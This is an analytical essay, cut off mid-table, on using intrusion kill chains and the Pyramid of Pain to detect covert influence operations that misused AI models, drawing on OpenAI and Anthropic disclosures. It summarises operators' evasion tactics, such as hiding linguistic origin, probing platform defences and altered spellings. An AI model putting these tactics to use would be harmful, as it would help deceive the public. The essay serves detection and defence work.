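# Using the Cyber Kill Chain and the Pyramid of Pain to detect coordinated AI influence campaigns

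## Influence campaigns and the traces they leave

An influence campaign, or influence operation, is an organised, deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments run campaigns against foreign publics and sometimes against their own citizens. Political groups also run them, as do companies that sell the service. Investigators at social media platforms, at the AI companies whose models operators now use, and in independent research groups try to catch them. These investigators have borrowed heavily from computer network security, including the intrusion kill chain, which divides an attack into phases, and the Pyramid of Pain, which ranks an attacker's traces by how hard they are to replace.

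OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an unusually elaborate case in which people very likely based in Russia used ChatGPT to write comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They told the model to hide any linguistic sign of where they came from. The comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and carried a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's expert articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

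### False content, open campaigning and coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Much of what the Institute copied was real scholarship, and the deception lay in who was publishing it and why. This is common in influence campaigns. Gleicher (2019), in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, wrote as Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy that most of the content in manipulation campaigns "isn't provably false" and would pass as ordinary political talk if real users had posted it. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a case from June 2026 that supports his point. Accounts that were probably Chinese posed as Americans of various backgrounds and attacked AI data centres, in part over household electricity bills. TechSpot, in the headline of *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), said the campaign used "facts that happen to be true". People who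 believe a false rumour and pass it on are mistaken, but they are not running an operation.

Platforms forbid "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", which means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or what they are doing. This definition follows Gleicher's early explanation of the term, quoted in Grégoire's *The Impact Assessment* (2021). Grégoire complains that nobody has ever defined the term clearly and that its meaning varies between platforms. Meta, Facebook's owner, has also changed its definition. Its *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2022) tied the term to efforts "to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal", with fake accounts at the centre. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, no longer includes public debate in the definition. The policy requires false identities at the centre of the operation and adversarial methods of evading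 detection or appearing authentic, so a network with no political aim would seem able to qualify. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, requires only that accounts, groups or pages operate together towards a shared goal, without requiring deception.

That last reading would also cover a good deal of honest politics. Party volunteers who post the same slogan on the same day are coordinating, as are strike supporters who share one another's videos, but they do so under their own names. Outsiders can find it hard to distinguish this from an inauthentic campaign. In 2020 the Philippine news site Rappler and the network-analysis company Graphika studied tweets about President Duterte, and Graphika judged the hostile ones to be organic. Grégoire recounts that it relied on the variety of communities taking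 part, most of them interested in entertainment and culture, and on features of the accounts. About 80% had more than 100 followers, and over 60% had used the hashtag #OustDuterte only once. These are reasonable grounds, though an operator with enough old accounts could imitate some of them. The legal scholar evelyn douek wrote, in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), that coordination and authenticity are "matters of degree" and that all sorts of actors will exploit the ambiguity.

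Facebook has sometimes acted against real people who coordinate, but it needed a separate rule to do so. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that the company introduced the rule in September 2021 and immediately used it against much of the German Querdenken network, which opposed pandemic restrictions.

### Actors, behaviour and content

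A platform can object to a campaign because of who runs it, how it operates or what it publishes. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) set out the usual version of this division. Manipulative actors act knowingly and hide their identities. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, automated or manual, that make a few people seem to have the influence of many. Harmful content is material that any reader can see and judge, such as hate speech, false medical advice or a doctored image.

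In one of her cases, the three came to light at different times. On 11 September 2014 a set of Twitter accounts spread news of a chemical accident and toxic fumes in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana, with videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax, and the coordination among the accounts became clear later. The platforms and the US government made a final attribution several years after that, to the Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg whose staff posted under false identities.

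François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, governments had focused on content, and technology companies had converged on behaviour. Content is a difficult basis for enforcement, both for the reason Gleicher gave and because a company that removes political speech because of its content has to defend a political judgement. Rules about actors are hard to apply because states hide behind outlets that look independent. When Twitter stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media in August 2019, François expected it to have trouble distinguishing those outlets from publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence. A platform can observe behaviour in its own records and punish it without taking a political side. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and said that it had acted on behaviour alone, although later analysis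 found hate speech and manipulated photographs among the posts.

European institutions also came to focus on behaviour, partly for political reasons. Hénin's *FIMI* (2023) explains the European Union's concept of "foreign information manipulation and interference", which its diplomatic service defines as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour". In his account, the European Commission focuses on behaviour because it finds it difficult to engage with political content and has to be careful about naming actors.

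Gleicher's 2019 policy was meant to base enforcement on behaviour, but it reserved the broadest penalties for campaigns by foreign actors or governments, so the company still considered who was responsible when choosing a punishment. Enforcement based on behaviour is also harder to hold to account. Anyone can read a post and dispute its removal, but outsiders see little of the account data behind a finding of coordination, and François called enforcement in this area opaque.

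### The vocabulary of an investigation

An asset is anything a campaign controls and uses. The Burke Institute operators' assets included a Telegram channel called American Observer, which posed as an American news outlet.

A persona is an invented identity that a campaign maintains on one or more platforms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that Russian operators created the persona Mia Clark, the supposed head of a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center, and that OpenAI named their campaign "Dark Clark" after her.

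An indicator is any observable information that describes a campaign and can help find more of it. For example, the Burke Institute's site mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", which pointed to machine translation from a Slavic language. Germans name that coalition after the traffic light, and *svetofor* is a Slavic word for "traffic light". Companies share indicators so that others can search with them, and Meta's 2022 report includes an appendix of them for that purpose.

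Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) describe how an operator works. A tactic is a broad step, a technique is the method used for it, and a procedure is the exact form the method takes. The Burke Institute's tactic was to make a front organisation look credible, and its technique was to fill a website with other people's scholarship. Its procedure included crediting a paper on migration governance to an Australian food scientist, with a photograph.

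In a takedown, a platform removes a group of assets that it attributes to one campaign, as Facebook did in the Philippines. Gleicher counted more than 50 networks that Facebook removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour in the year before October 2019.

### Detecting, attributing and measuring

Detection means establishing that a set of assets belongs to one deceptive effort, and attribution means identifying who is responsible. Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes both in the guide to investigations by Jackson, Smith and colleagues. His team studied 940 accounts and 3.6 million tweets that Twitter had released in August 2019 and linked to the Chinese government. Accounts that had once advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment had switched together to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. This was evidence of coordination, but it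 did not identify a sponsor. To identify one, the team looked at posting times, which matched working hours in Beijing regardless of where the accounts claimed to be. It also considered Twitter's statement that some of the accounts had connected from unblocked addresses in mainland China, where the state blocks the site. The team still offered only a hypothesis about how the government was connected to the accounts, which was that a proxy had bought them for it on a commercial market.

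Jackson and colleagues warn that a wrong finding of coordination can get authentic people censored, while a wrong attribution to a foreign state can lead to sanctions or retaliation under false pretences. A company can act without full attribution. For example, CyberScoop reports that OpenAI shut down the Dark Clark accounts without tying them to any particular Russian government body.

A campaign's effect is hard to measure. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) defines an effect strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. View and follower counts are at best intermediate evidence of such a change. Platforms rarely have the data to make that comparison, so most public reports describe how far a campaign spread.

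### What generative AI does for operators

Operators mostly use AI models for ordinary office and creative work. One of the people behind the Burke Institute had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) lists similar work: short comments, political cartoons, edits to work reports, and help designing systems to monitor social media. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the Dark Clark operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit material and to write reports for their superiors. They also spread fake audio, including a clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. An Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed at the same time used at least seven invented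 journalists to pitch articles to real publications.

Automated accounts predate these language models; François listed "bot armies" in 2019. A language model can write varied messages for such accounts. In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that an "influence-as-a-service" business had used Claude and a stock of fake personas to promote political narratives for its clients.

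These campaigns are only partly synthetic. The articles on the Burke Institute's site did not come from OpenAI's models. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the Social Research Center's output was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they worked for Russians. Operators also move between AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the actor behind an operation that OpenAI had disrupted the year before to another operation, which Anthropic had exposed.

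Administrative records can expose an operator's role in a campaign. Dark Clark's internal reports discussed wage scales and decisions about hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russian group probably controlled the Center rather than merely watching it or working for it. Social media platforms would not have found this evidence in the posts.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale* (2020) proposed what is now the usual measure of how far a campaign has spread. Nimmo wanted a scale that investigators could apply as soon as they found an operation, using evidence that others could check. The scale has six categories.

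| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

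OpenAI rates its cases this way, and few rise above One or Two. It placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One and the Burke Institute at the lower end of Three. In October 2026 it gave the Iranian campaign a Four and Dark Clark a Five, the first operations it had reported that it considered high-impact. Dark Clark had provoked fact-checks and official denials. The Bolivian government, for example, issued a denial after a fake recording claimed that the authorities were about to cut off water to La Paz. The borders between categories leave some room for judgement, since a government denial is arguably close to the "policy response" of Category Six.

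An operation can receive a high category even if few people were persuaded by the material or even read it. CyberScoop reports that the Iranian personas placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, but the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Ratings can also rest on thin evidence. OpenAI put the Stop News operation in Category Three in October 2024, largely because of apparent "information partnerships". A year later, OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos with an AI newsreader, but saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media.

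The scale also works poorly for some campaigns. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits operations that seek virality but not those that don't need wide exposure. Anthropic had made the same point about the service it exposed in 2025, whose personas built relationships and became part of communities. A campaign that won the trust of a few hundred well-chosen people might never be rated above Category One.

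By the time a campaign receives a high rating, newspapers have already printed its material or politicians have repeated it. Platforms would rather find it earlier, and network defenders have long looked for intruders before they do damage. Many people in the field have noticed the parallel. François quotes the security analyst Clint Watts, who called the operators "Advanced Persistent Manipulators" after the "advanced persistent threats" of hacking, and Hénin suggests that investigators might recognise them by their working habits, as they do hackers. Can a platform use models built for network intrusions to decide where to look for a campaign and which of its traces to act on?

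## How the intrusion kill chain works

In the early 2000s most companies defended their networks against worms, programs that spread by themselves to any computer with the right flaw. Because everyone faced the same code, one company's warning helped all the others. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin also faced intruders who customised their malware for a few targets, operated it by hand and kept coming back for years. Eric Hutchins, who worked there, recalls in Splunk's *Bluenomicon*, a collection of essays by network defenders, that standard procedures started only once an intruder had got in, and his team wanted to start earlier. At a meeting with the US Air Force he heard an officer use the term "kill chain" for the steps in hitting a target, all of which must succeed for the strike to succeed: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

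In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin applied the idea of a kill chain to the attacker. They divided an intrusion into seven phases and argued that a defender who blocks any one of them defeats the whole attempt. Security teams still use the list. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) presents the same seven phases as one of two concepts that "revolutionized cyber defense". Hutchins later moved to Meta to work against influence operations, and in 2023 he and Ben Nimmo published a ten-phase model for them.

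### The seven phases

Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion as an operation in which the attacker must get a malicious payload across a trusted boundary, establish a presence inside, and use that presence to pursue their objective.

The chain begins with *reconnaissance*, in which the attacker chooses and studies targets. An attacker who plans to use email needs addresses and a subject that the recipients will believe, and conference proceedings and mailing lists can supply both. Often the only trace is a visit to a public web page. Michael Cloppert described an earlier, six-stage version of the chain in *Security Intelligence*, written for the SANS security training institute, and warned that such visits are often indistinguishable from normal activity. They are mostly useful in hindsight. Hutchins remembers several occasions when his team matched a malicious email to earlier visits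 to the company's website, sometimes with the search terms that had brought the visitor there, but he calls these by far the exception.

In *weaponisation*, the attacker puts an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in the same file as a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer. The file is often a PDF or Microsoft Office document. The attacker usually builds it with an automated tool, out of the victim's sight, but the tool leaves marks in the file, such as the way it disguises the code. An attacker may keep these marks while changing much else. Cloppert compared them to the difference between Soviet and American ways of wiring a warhead to its detonator.

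*Delivery* gets the file to the target. Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed Martin's incident response team most often saw files arrive through email attachments, websites and USB drives. An email leaves behind a sender's address, a subject, a text and headers, which record where the message came from and which program sent it. In *exploitation*, the attacker's code runs. This usually depends on a flaw in an application or operating system, but an attacker can also persuade somebody to run it. Analysts can record which flaw the attacker used and the code that triggered it.

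*Installation* puts the trojan or another backdoor on the computer so that the attacker keeps access, and it leaves files with particular names in particular folders. In *command and control*, the infected computer contacts the attacker's server, and the attacker can then type commands into the victim's network. The server's address and the traffic pattern are both traces. The *actions on objectives* come last. Attackers most often collect data, encrypt it and send it out, but some want to alter or destroy data, or to use the computer to reach others. Audit logs may show these actions, though possibly after the data has gone.

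The phases also gave Lockheed Martin a way to rank alerts. While setting up a system to collect alerts, Hutchins and Cloppert noticed that they had been judging each one by the reliability of the sensor that produced it. They decided that the stage of the intrusion it revealed mattered more. For example, a sign of data leaving the network is more urgent than a suspicious email.

### Indicators and their life cycle

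Hutchins and colleagues distinguish three types of indicator. *Atomic* indicators, such as an email address or an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), lose their meaning if broken into smaller parts. Analysts derive *computed* indicators from incident data. The usual example is a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents that is the same for every exact copy of the file. *Behavioural* indicators combine the other two into a description of how an intruder works. For example, an intruder might first use a backdoor that sends a certain kind of traffic to a certain address at a certain rate, and later replace it with a file that has a known hash. Cloppert treats behavioural indicators as another name for tactics, techniques and procedures.

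Analysts *reveal* an indicator by investigating an incident or receiving it from a partner. The indicator becomes *mature* once they have worked out how to search for it and built it into their tools. It is *utilised* when those tools find matching activity. Investigating that activity usually reveals more indicators, which go through the same cycle. Cloppert adds that a newly found indicator is also a reason to search old records, which may uncover an attack that nobody noticed.

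The cycle runs the same way when an indicator is bad. Hutchins and colleagues warn that careless analysts can apply their methods to the wrong attackers or to "benign activity altogether". Lockheed Martin made this mistake with a group called APT3, which used an email program that inserted random IP addresses into the headers. Hutchins admits that his team repeatedly and wrongly concluded that the organisations at those addresses had been compromised, and took a long time to find the mistake. Even a correct atomic indicator can mislead, because an attack may come from a site that also has honest users. Cloppert recommends checking historical data for innocent uses of an indicator before treating it as hostile.

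### The course-of-action matrix

To turn the phases into a plan, Hutchins and colleagues draw a table with a row for each phase and a column for each of six courses of action: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. The six verbs come from American military doctrine on information operations. A defender writes into each cell whatever tool does that job at that phase. Three of their rows, in slightly plainer words, look like this:

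| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt | Degrade | Deceive | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter | Antivirus scan in transit | Queuing | | |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Software patch | Data execution prevention | | | |
| Command and control | Intrusion detection on the network | Firewall rule | Intrusion prevention on the network | Tarpit | DNS redirect | |

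At the exploitation stage, for example, a patch removes the flaw that the exploit needs, while data execution prevention interrupts the exploit after it has started. At the command and control stage, a tarpit slows the attacker's connection, and a DNS redirect sends the infected computer to a different server from the one it requested.

The table has 42 cells, and the paper fills 22 of them. It lists a way to detect the intruder in every phase. It lists nothing under "destroy", perhaps because a private company has few lawful ways to destroy an attacker's equipment. The two earliest phases have entries only under "detect" and "deny". The "deny" cell is empty for actions on objectives, where the paper lists only logging, slowing the traffic down and a decoy system to waste the intruder's time.

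A company fills in the table for its own network and spends money on the gaps. Hutchins writes that this approach changed his team's idea of defence in depth from having two firewalls instead of one to blocking an attacker at two phases instead of one. The attacker never has to change what they do in a phase that the defender can neither detect nor block. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by one attacker over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery and discovered a new exploit in the process. In March the attacker used the same exploit but got past the December defences against weaponisation and delivery by changing both. Another defence still held, and by June the company had defences in place from weaponisation to command and control.

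### Working backwards and forwards from a detection

An alert usually shows one phase of an intrusion. Since each phase depends on the earlier ones, an analyst who finds a computer contacting a hostile server can assume that someone delivered a file, its exploit ran, and it installed something. The analyst then looks for evidence of each step. This takes longer than just cleaning the computer, but the team needs to find the email that delivered the file to block others like it. If the records needed to reconstruct a phase don't exist, the company learns which ones to start keeping.

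Hutchins and colleagues ask for the same effort when an attack is blocked. If a filter blocks an email because of its sender, for example, the attachment may still contain a new exploit, a new backdoor and the address of a new control server. Analysts who take the attachment apart can infer what would have happened next, which Hutchins and colleagues call synthesis. They can then prepare for the same backdoor arriving from a sender that the filter does not block. Cloppert gives this as the reason to study failed attacks.

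Others have used the chain purely in hindsight. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) applied it to the theft of financial and personal information on as many as 110 million customers of the retailer Target. Investigators can use this kind of inquiry to find the points where a defence might have worked, but unlike an analyst looking at a single alert, they already know how the attack ended.

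### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's case study follows three malicious emails to Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009, five employees who had all received similar emails before got a message sent in the name of a real employee of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had documented in February but did not patch until 10 March. If anyone had opened the PDF, the exploit would have installed a backdoor and displayed a harmless nomination form. The form was an exact copy of one on the Institute's website, so the analysts could tell that the attacker had done some of the reconnaissance there.

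Another email came the next day, and a very different one on 23 March.

| Phase | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Five recipients; form from the Institute's site | New recipients; conference PDF from the same site | New recipients; harmless PowerPoint file |
| Weaponisation | Encryption algorithm with key 1 | Same algorithm and key | Same algorithm, key 2 |
| Delivery: sender | Address A | Address A | Address B |
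| Delivery: IP address | Address 1 | Address 2 | Address 2 |
| Delivery: subject | Technical committees | Missile defence conference | "Celebrities Without Makeup" |
| Exploitation | Known Acrobat flaw | Same flaw and code | Previously unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Installation | Installer and backdoor | Same | Same |
| Command and control | Control server | Same | Same |
| Actions on objectives | None | None | None |

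Lockheed Martin stopped the last attack at delivery because it recognised the overlap with the earlier ones. The attacker had connected to the webmail service from the same IP address as on 4 March, and had used the same encryption algorithm, installer, backdoor and control server. The encryption key was new, but this was a small change, since the algorithm was trivial and an 8-bit key has only 256 possible values. A company that had blocked only the first sender, or watched only for emails about aerospace conferences, would have let the last email through. Patching would not have helped either, because Microsoft acknowledged the PowerPoint flaw ten days after the email arrived and issued a patch on 12 May, seven weeks after the email.

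Hutchins and colleagues call the traces that recur most consistently across intrusions *key indicators*. Analysts use these to link separate attempts into one intrusion campaign, and the more often an indicator has appeared, the more confidently they can expect it again. The best indicators are hard for the attacker to notice or change, and the Pyramid of Pain later ranked indicators by how hard they are to change. In Hutchins's early work, the senders and subjects of malicious emails changed constantly, but some header strings stayed the same. One of these, "fisherxp", seemed to be the name of the sending computer, so his team blocked every email that contained it. In 2018, a blog identified "fisherxp" as the alias of a member of the hacking group APT10. Another string identified the email program Foxmail, so blocking it meant blocking everyone who used Foxmail.

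Defenders could use "fisherxp" long before anyone knew whose it was. Hutchins and colleagues focus more on how intruders operate than on who they are, and treat attribution as a possible by-product. Cloppert compares an analyst to someone who learns to recognize one person's shadow in a crowd by how it moves, without ever being sure whose it is.

The March case is good evidence of how the method works but weak evidence of how often it works. Lockheed Martin chose and described the case, which covers one attacker over three weeks. There is no count of the intrusions that shared nothing with earlier ones and got through.

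### What has to be true of the attacker

Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders", contrary to the common view in security. The conclusion depends on four assumptions, only some of which they state outright. Attackers must complete the steps, cross a defended boundary, reuse things to save money, and leave traces that legitimate users do not.

Blocking one step stops an attack if the step was necessary and the attacker cannot easily try again by another route. Hutchins reverses the usual complaint about defence by arguing that the attacker has to complete every step, so the defender needs to block only one. The steps do not need a fixed order, and Cloppert had already written that some phases can run in parallel and that the earlier ones can change places. A persistent attacker will try again, and the argument then relies on the attacker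 reusing something from the earlier attempt.

The boundary is the edge of the company's network. Inside it, the company owns the computers, employs nearly all the users and may inspect whatever arrives. An outsider who wants the data has to get in. Many of the entries in the matrix, such as the firewall rules and the proxy filter, work because the company can place them at that edge. Hutchins and colleagues mention a laptop taken outside the protected network as a case that ordinary incident response would miss.

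Hutchins and colleagues write that adversaries have to reuse their tools and infrastructure for an intrusion "to be economical". Their March 2009 case fits this claim, since the attacker used a valuable, previously unknown exploit in an email that carried an old backdoor. But the paper gives no figures for the cost of a new backdoor or server, and it leaves modelling the attacker's costs and benefits to future research. If replacements became cheap enough, each attempt could look new, and the defender would learn little from earlier ones.

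Finally, a defender has to be able to act on a trace without harming innocent people. The hash of a custom backdoor is nearly ideal, because no employee has a reason to possess that file. IP addresses are worse, and visits to a public website are nearly useless alone. The later phases of an intrusion tend to leave traces that are easier to distinguish from innocent activity than those of reconnaissance, because by then the attacker has put things on the network that do not belong there. All four assumptions hold less well for influence campaigns, especially this one.

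### Criticism from within security

By 2014 some practitioners thought the chain led defenders to focus on the wrong things. In *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, Engel (2014) objected that six of its seven steps concern getting in, which may take little time, while the seventh can take months and thousands of small actions. He also thought defenders could do nothing about the first three steps, and that the chain was "completely malware-focused", with no place for a disloyal employee or an intruder who logs in remotely without malware. He advised companies to concentrate on the seventh step and look for changes in the behaviour of users and computers. Engel had founded a behavioural analytics company, so he had a commercial interest in this advice.

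He was too pessimistic about the early steps. In March 2009, Lockheed Martin could recognise a weaponised file and block its delivery, even though it could not watch the attacker make it. His complaint about malware has held up much better. In CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the security company's detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders used valid passwords and other access that the victims' systems already trusted. One company's detections are not a count of all attacks, but an intruder with a working password can skip the exploit and the backdoor and looks much like the employee whose password it is, which weakens two of the assumptions.

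*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) criticises the kill chain as an idealised sequence that attackers do not always follow, and as too general to connect easily with particular defences. It prefers ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the research organisation MITRE. ATT&CK lists techniques under 14 tactics, which have no fixed order because attackers may skip some or return to earlier ones. The catalogue is more detailed than the kill chain, but it does not imply that blocking one step stops the attack.

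Paul Pols tried to repair the chain in *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*, a Leiden University master's thesis named after a Russian hacking group. His "Unified Kill Chain" combines the competing versions and adds tactics from ATT&CK to Lockheed Martin's phases, so that it covers an intruder's movements inside the network as well as the entry. Analysts can select and arrange the phases to fit a particular attacker. This addresses much of Engel's criticism, but it also makes the model longer, and the more phases an attacker can skip, the less a defender gains by blocking one.

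Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, objects to the reasoning that all versions of the chain share, so a longer chain does not answer her. She observed security organisations in Norway, the United States and Britain between 2018 and 2020 and interviewed practitioners in several more countries. In her view, the chain gives analysts categories of threat in advance, which influence what they search for and how they interpret what they find. In a hypothetical case, an analyst who detects an installation will look next for command and control and may neglect the intruder's other movements through the network. Muller also reports that analysts choose their own tools and differ in what they consider worth recording, so they have some freedom. Still, any checklist carries this risk, and the 2011 paper partly acknowledges it in its warning about benign activity.

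Muller traces this way of thinking to American military targeting, which assumes that an enemy exists but is hard to find. She argues that it commits an organisation to constant monitoring, because each detection informs the search for the next. A company can defend constant monitoring on a network it owns and its employees use for work. On a social media platform, the same policy would mean monitoring the public, most of whom have nothing to do with any campaign.

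## Kill chains rewritten for influence operations

Most influence campaigns don't use exploits or backdoors, so a kill chain for them needs different steps. Analysts have proposed at least eight versions since 2019. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023) compared several of them in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* before presenting their own, and noticed that some describe an operator's tactics and others the overall strategy. The difference matters to defenders because a platform can block an account with a fake name but can do little about the social divisions that the account exploits.

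### What counts as a step

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote a chain made up mostly of strategies. His *Influence Operations Kill Chain* updates seven "commandments" from a New York Times video series about Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign of the 1980s that blamed the United States for AIDS. The first step is to find the cracks in a society, and Schneier's defence against it is to strengthen institutions. Later steps in his first draft, *Towards an Information Operations Kill Chain* (2019), include concealing who is behind the story, cultivating "useful idiots" who will amplify it, denying involvement and playing the long game. Schneier was writing for intelligence agencies, the media and educators as well as for technology companies, and a company could block few of his steps on a particular day. A government's denial, for example, comes after its campaign has run.

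In the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Advanced Persistent Manipulators Part Three Social Media Kill Chain*, from July 2019, Clint Watts argued that the social media industry needed its own kill chain because some companies were following only parts of one. His begins with "staging", the preparation for a campaign. The Norwegian defence researcher Arild Bergh also adapted the kill chain in *Understanding Influence Operations in Social Media* (2020), where he treats a campaign as a series of linked stages meant to get the audience to act differently.

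Two of the schemes are about AI. Katerina Sedova and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published the RICHDATA framework in December 2021. It sets out the stages of a disinformation campaign, as the first part of a study of how AI might change them. Sedova also worked with Josh Goldstein and others on *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which follows text from the AI model to the reader in four stages: model construction, model access, content dissemination, and belief formation. Someone could intervene at each stage, so the scheme suits AI developers and policymakers choosing between safeguards, but it would be little help to an investigator with a suspicious group of accounts.

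AMITT, a catalogue that volunteers from information security and other fields created in 2019, has much smaller steps, such as creating fake social media profiles, pages or groups. *Structured Process for Information Campaign Evaluation (SP!CE)* (Venhaus, Fulk and colleagues, 2021) extended AMITT for MITRE, which also maintains ATT&CK. It divides a campaign into planning, enabling and engaging, and adds scores for how well the campaign was run and how much it affected its audience. Besides helping analysts of foreign campaigns, SP!CE has the stated purpose of helping American planners design better influence campaigns. Analysts usually have to guess at steps such as "determine strategic objectives", which a planner can fill in from memory.

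### The Online Operations Kill Chain

Nimmo and Hutchins based their chain on the cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handled, which included hacking, scams and harassment. They found the vocabulary of existing models ambiguous, since "exploitation" could mean running unauthorised code on a victim's computer or amplifying a story with bots. They also objected that each model covered only one kind of abuse, although real operations mix them. An operation known as Ghostwriter, for example, combined hacking with disinformation, and investigators who used a model of only one could miss the other.

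Their Online Operations Kill Chain has ten phases:

1. *Acquiring assets*: obtaining whatever the operation will use, from email addresses to office space.
2. *Disguising assets*: making them look authentic, for example with a stolen profile picture.
3. *Gathering information*: studying targets and topics, by hand or automatically.
4. *Coordinating and planning*: organising the work, whether in an encrypted chat or a public spreadsheet.
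5. *Testing platform defences*: posting variations of a message to see which ones the platform catches.
6. *Evading detection*: repeatedly getting around those defences, as when French anti-vaccine activists wrote "vaxcin".
7. *Indiscriminate engagement*: publishing without any apparent effort to reach a particular audience.
8. *Targeted engagement*: putting material in front of chosen people through advertisements, hashtags or emails.
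9. *Compromising assets*: taking over other people's accounts or information, or trying to.
10. *Enabling longevity*: surviving a takedown or continuing after exposure.

Nimmo and Hutchins treat each phase as a tactic and divide it into techniques and procedures. In the first phase, for example, acquiring an email address is a technique, and acquiring an encrypted address from a specific provider is a procedure.

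Some of the phases are easy to confuse. A disguise, such as a persona's name and face, is mostly fixed, whereas operators have to keep evading detection, for example by changing IP addresses. "Engagement" means trying to reach people, even if nobody responds. The Chinese operation Spamouflage often posted videos with no hashtags or mentions, which Nimmo and Hutchins call "post and pray". They count its use of popular hashtags as targeted engagement, even though usually only its own accounts reacted.

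Most other kill chains begin with reconnaissance, but this one starts earlier, because somebody who wants to study people on social media will probably need an account first, and before that an IP address and an email address or phone number. Starting with these also lets defenders look for ways to act before a campaign publishes anything. Nimmo and Hutchins imagine an operator who registers accounts with addresses from an unusual email provider, gives them AI-generated faces, and uses them to spread links to state media. If a platform learned to recognise the combination of provider and face, it might remove the operator's next accounts before they posted. Outside researchers may not be able to see these early phases, because the platforms and technology companies hold most of the records.

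Investigators using the chain record only what they can observe directly or demonstrate with high confidence. For example, if a fake account's profile links to an encrypted messaging app, they can record that the operation uses the app. They leave out the operation's strategic goal, which they can only hypothesise about. Much of Schneier's chain and the planning part of SP!CE would not meet this standard.

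Nimmo and Hutchins included scams and espionage because these also need accounts, disguises and ways to reach people. With a common record, investigators can look for methods that recur across different kinds of abuse. If AI-generated faces also turned up in spam, harassment and espionage networks but the unusual email provider did not, a platform would do better to work on detecting the faces first.

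The phases are also modular, so an operation can skip some of them. This lets the chain describe more cases, but it weakens the reason for calling it a chain, since blocking a phase stops an operation only if the operator needs that phase. Preventing account theft, for example, does not affect an operation that never steals accounts. Nimmo and Hutchins write at one point that disrupting a tactic can disrupt "an entire operation", and at another that breaking a link can disrupt "at least part" of one, a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

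The tenth phase also covers operations that survive a takedown. Spamouflage replaced one lost Twitter persona by acquiring older accounts, giving them the same name and picture, and announcing, "This is my new account." Nimmo and Hutchins call an operation new only if it changes most of its procedures in the first two phases. People linked to the Internet Research Agency met this standard in 2020 when they set up in Ghana with new premises and new accounts, posing as a local charity. A harassment network that returned with its old branding and IP addresses would count as the same operation.

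### A filled-in case: PeaceData

In 2020 the Internet Research Agency ran a website called PeaceData and recruited freelance writers who did not know whom they were working for. Nimmo and Hutchins's analysis of it, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| Phase | PeaceData |
|---|---|
| Acquiring assets | Email addresses, a PayPal account, social media accounts, inauthentic followers, two websites |
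| Disguising assets | AI-generated profile pictures; an invented media brand with invented editors, present on several platforms |
| Gathering information | Copying news articles; searching for freelancers and suitable job sites |
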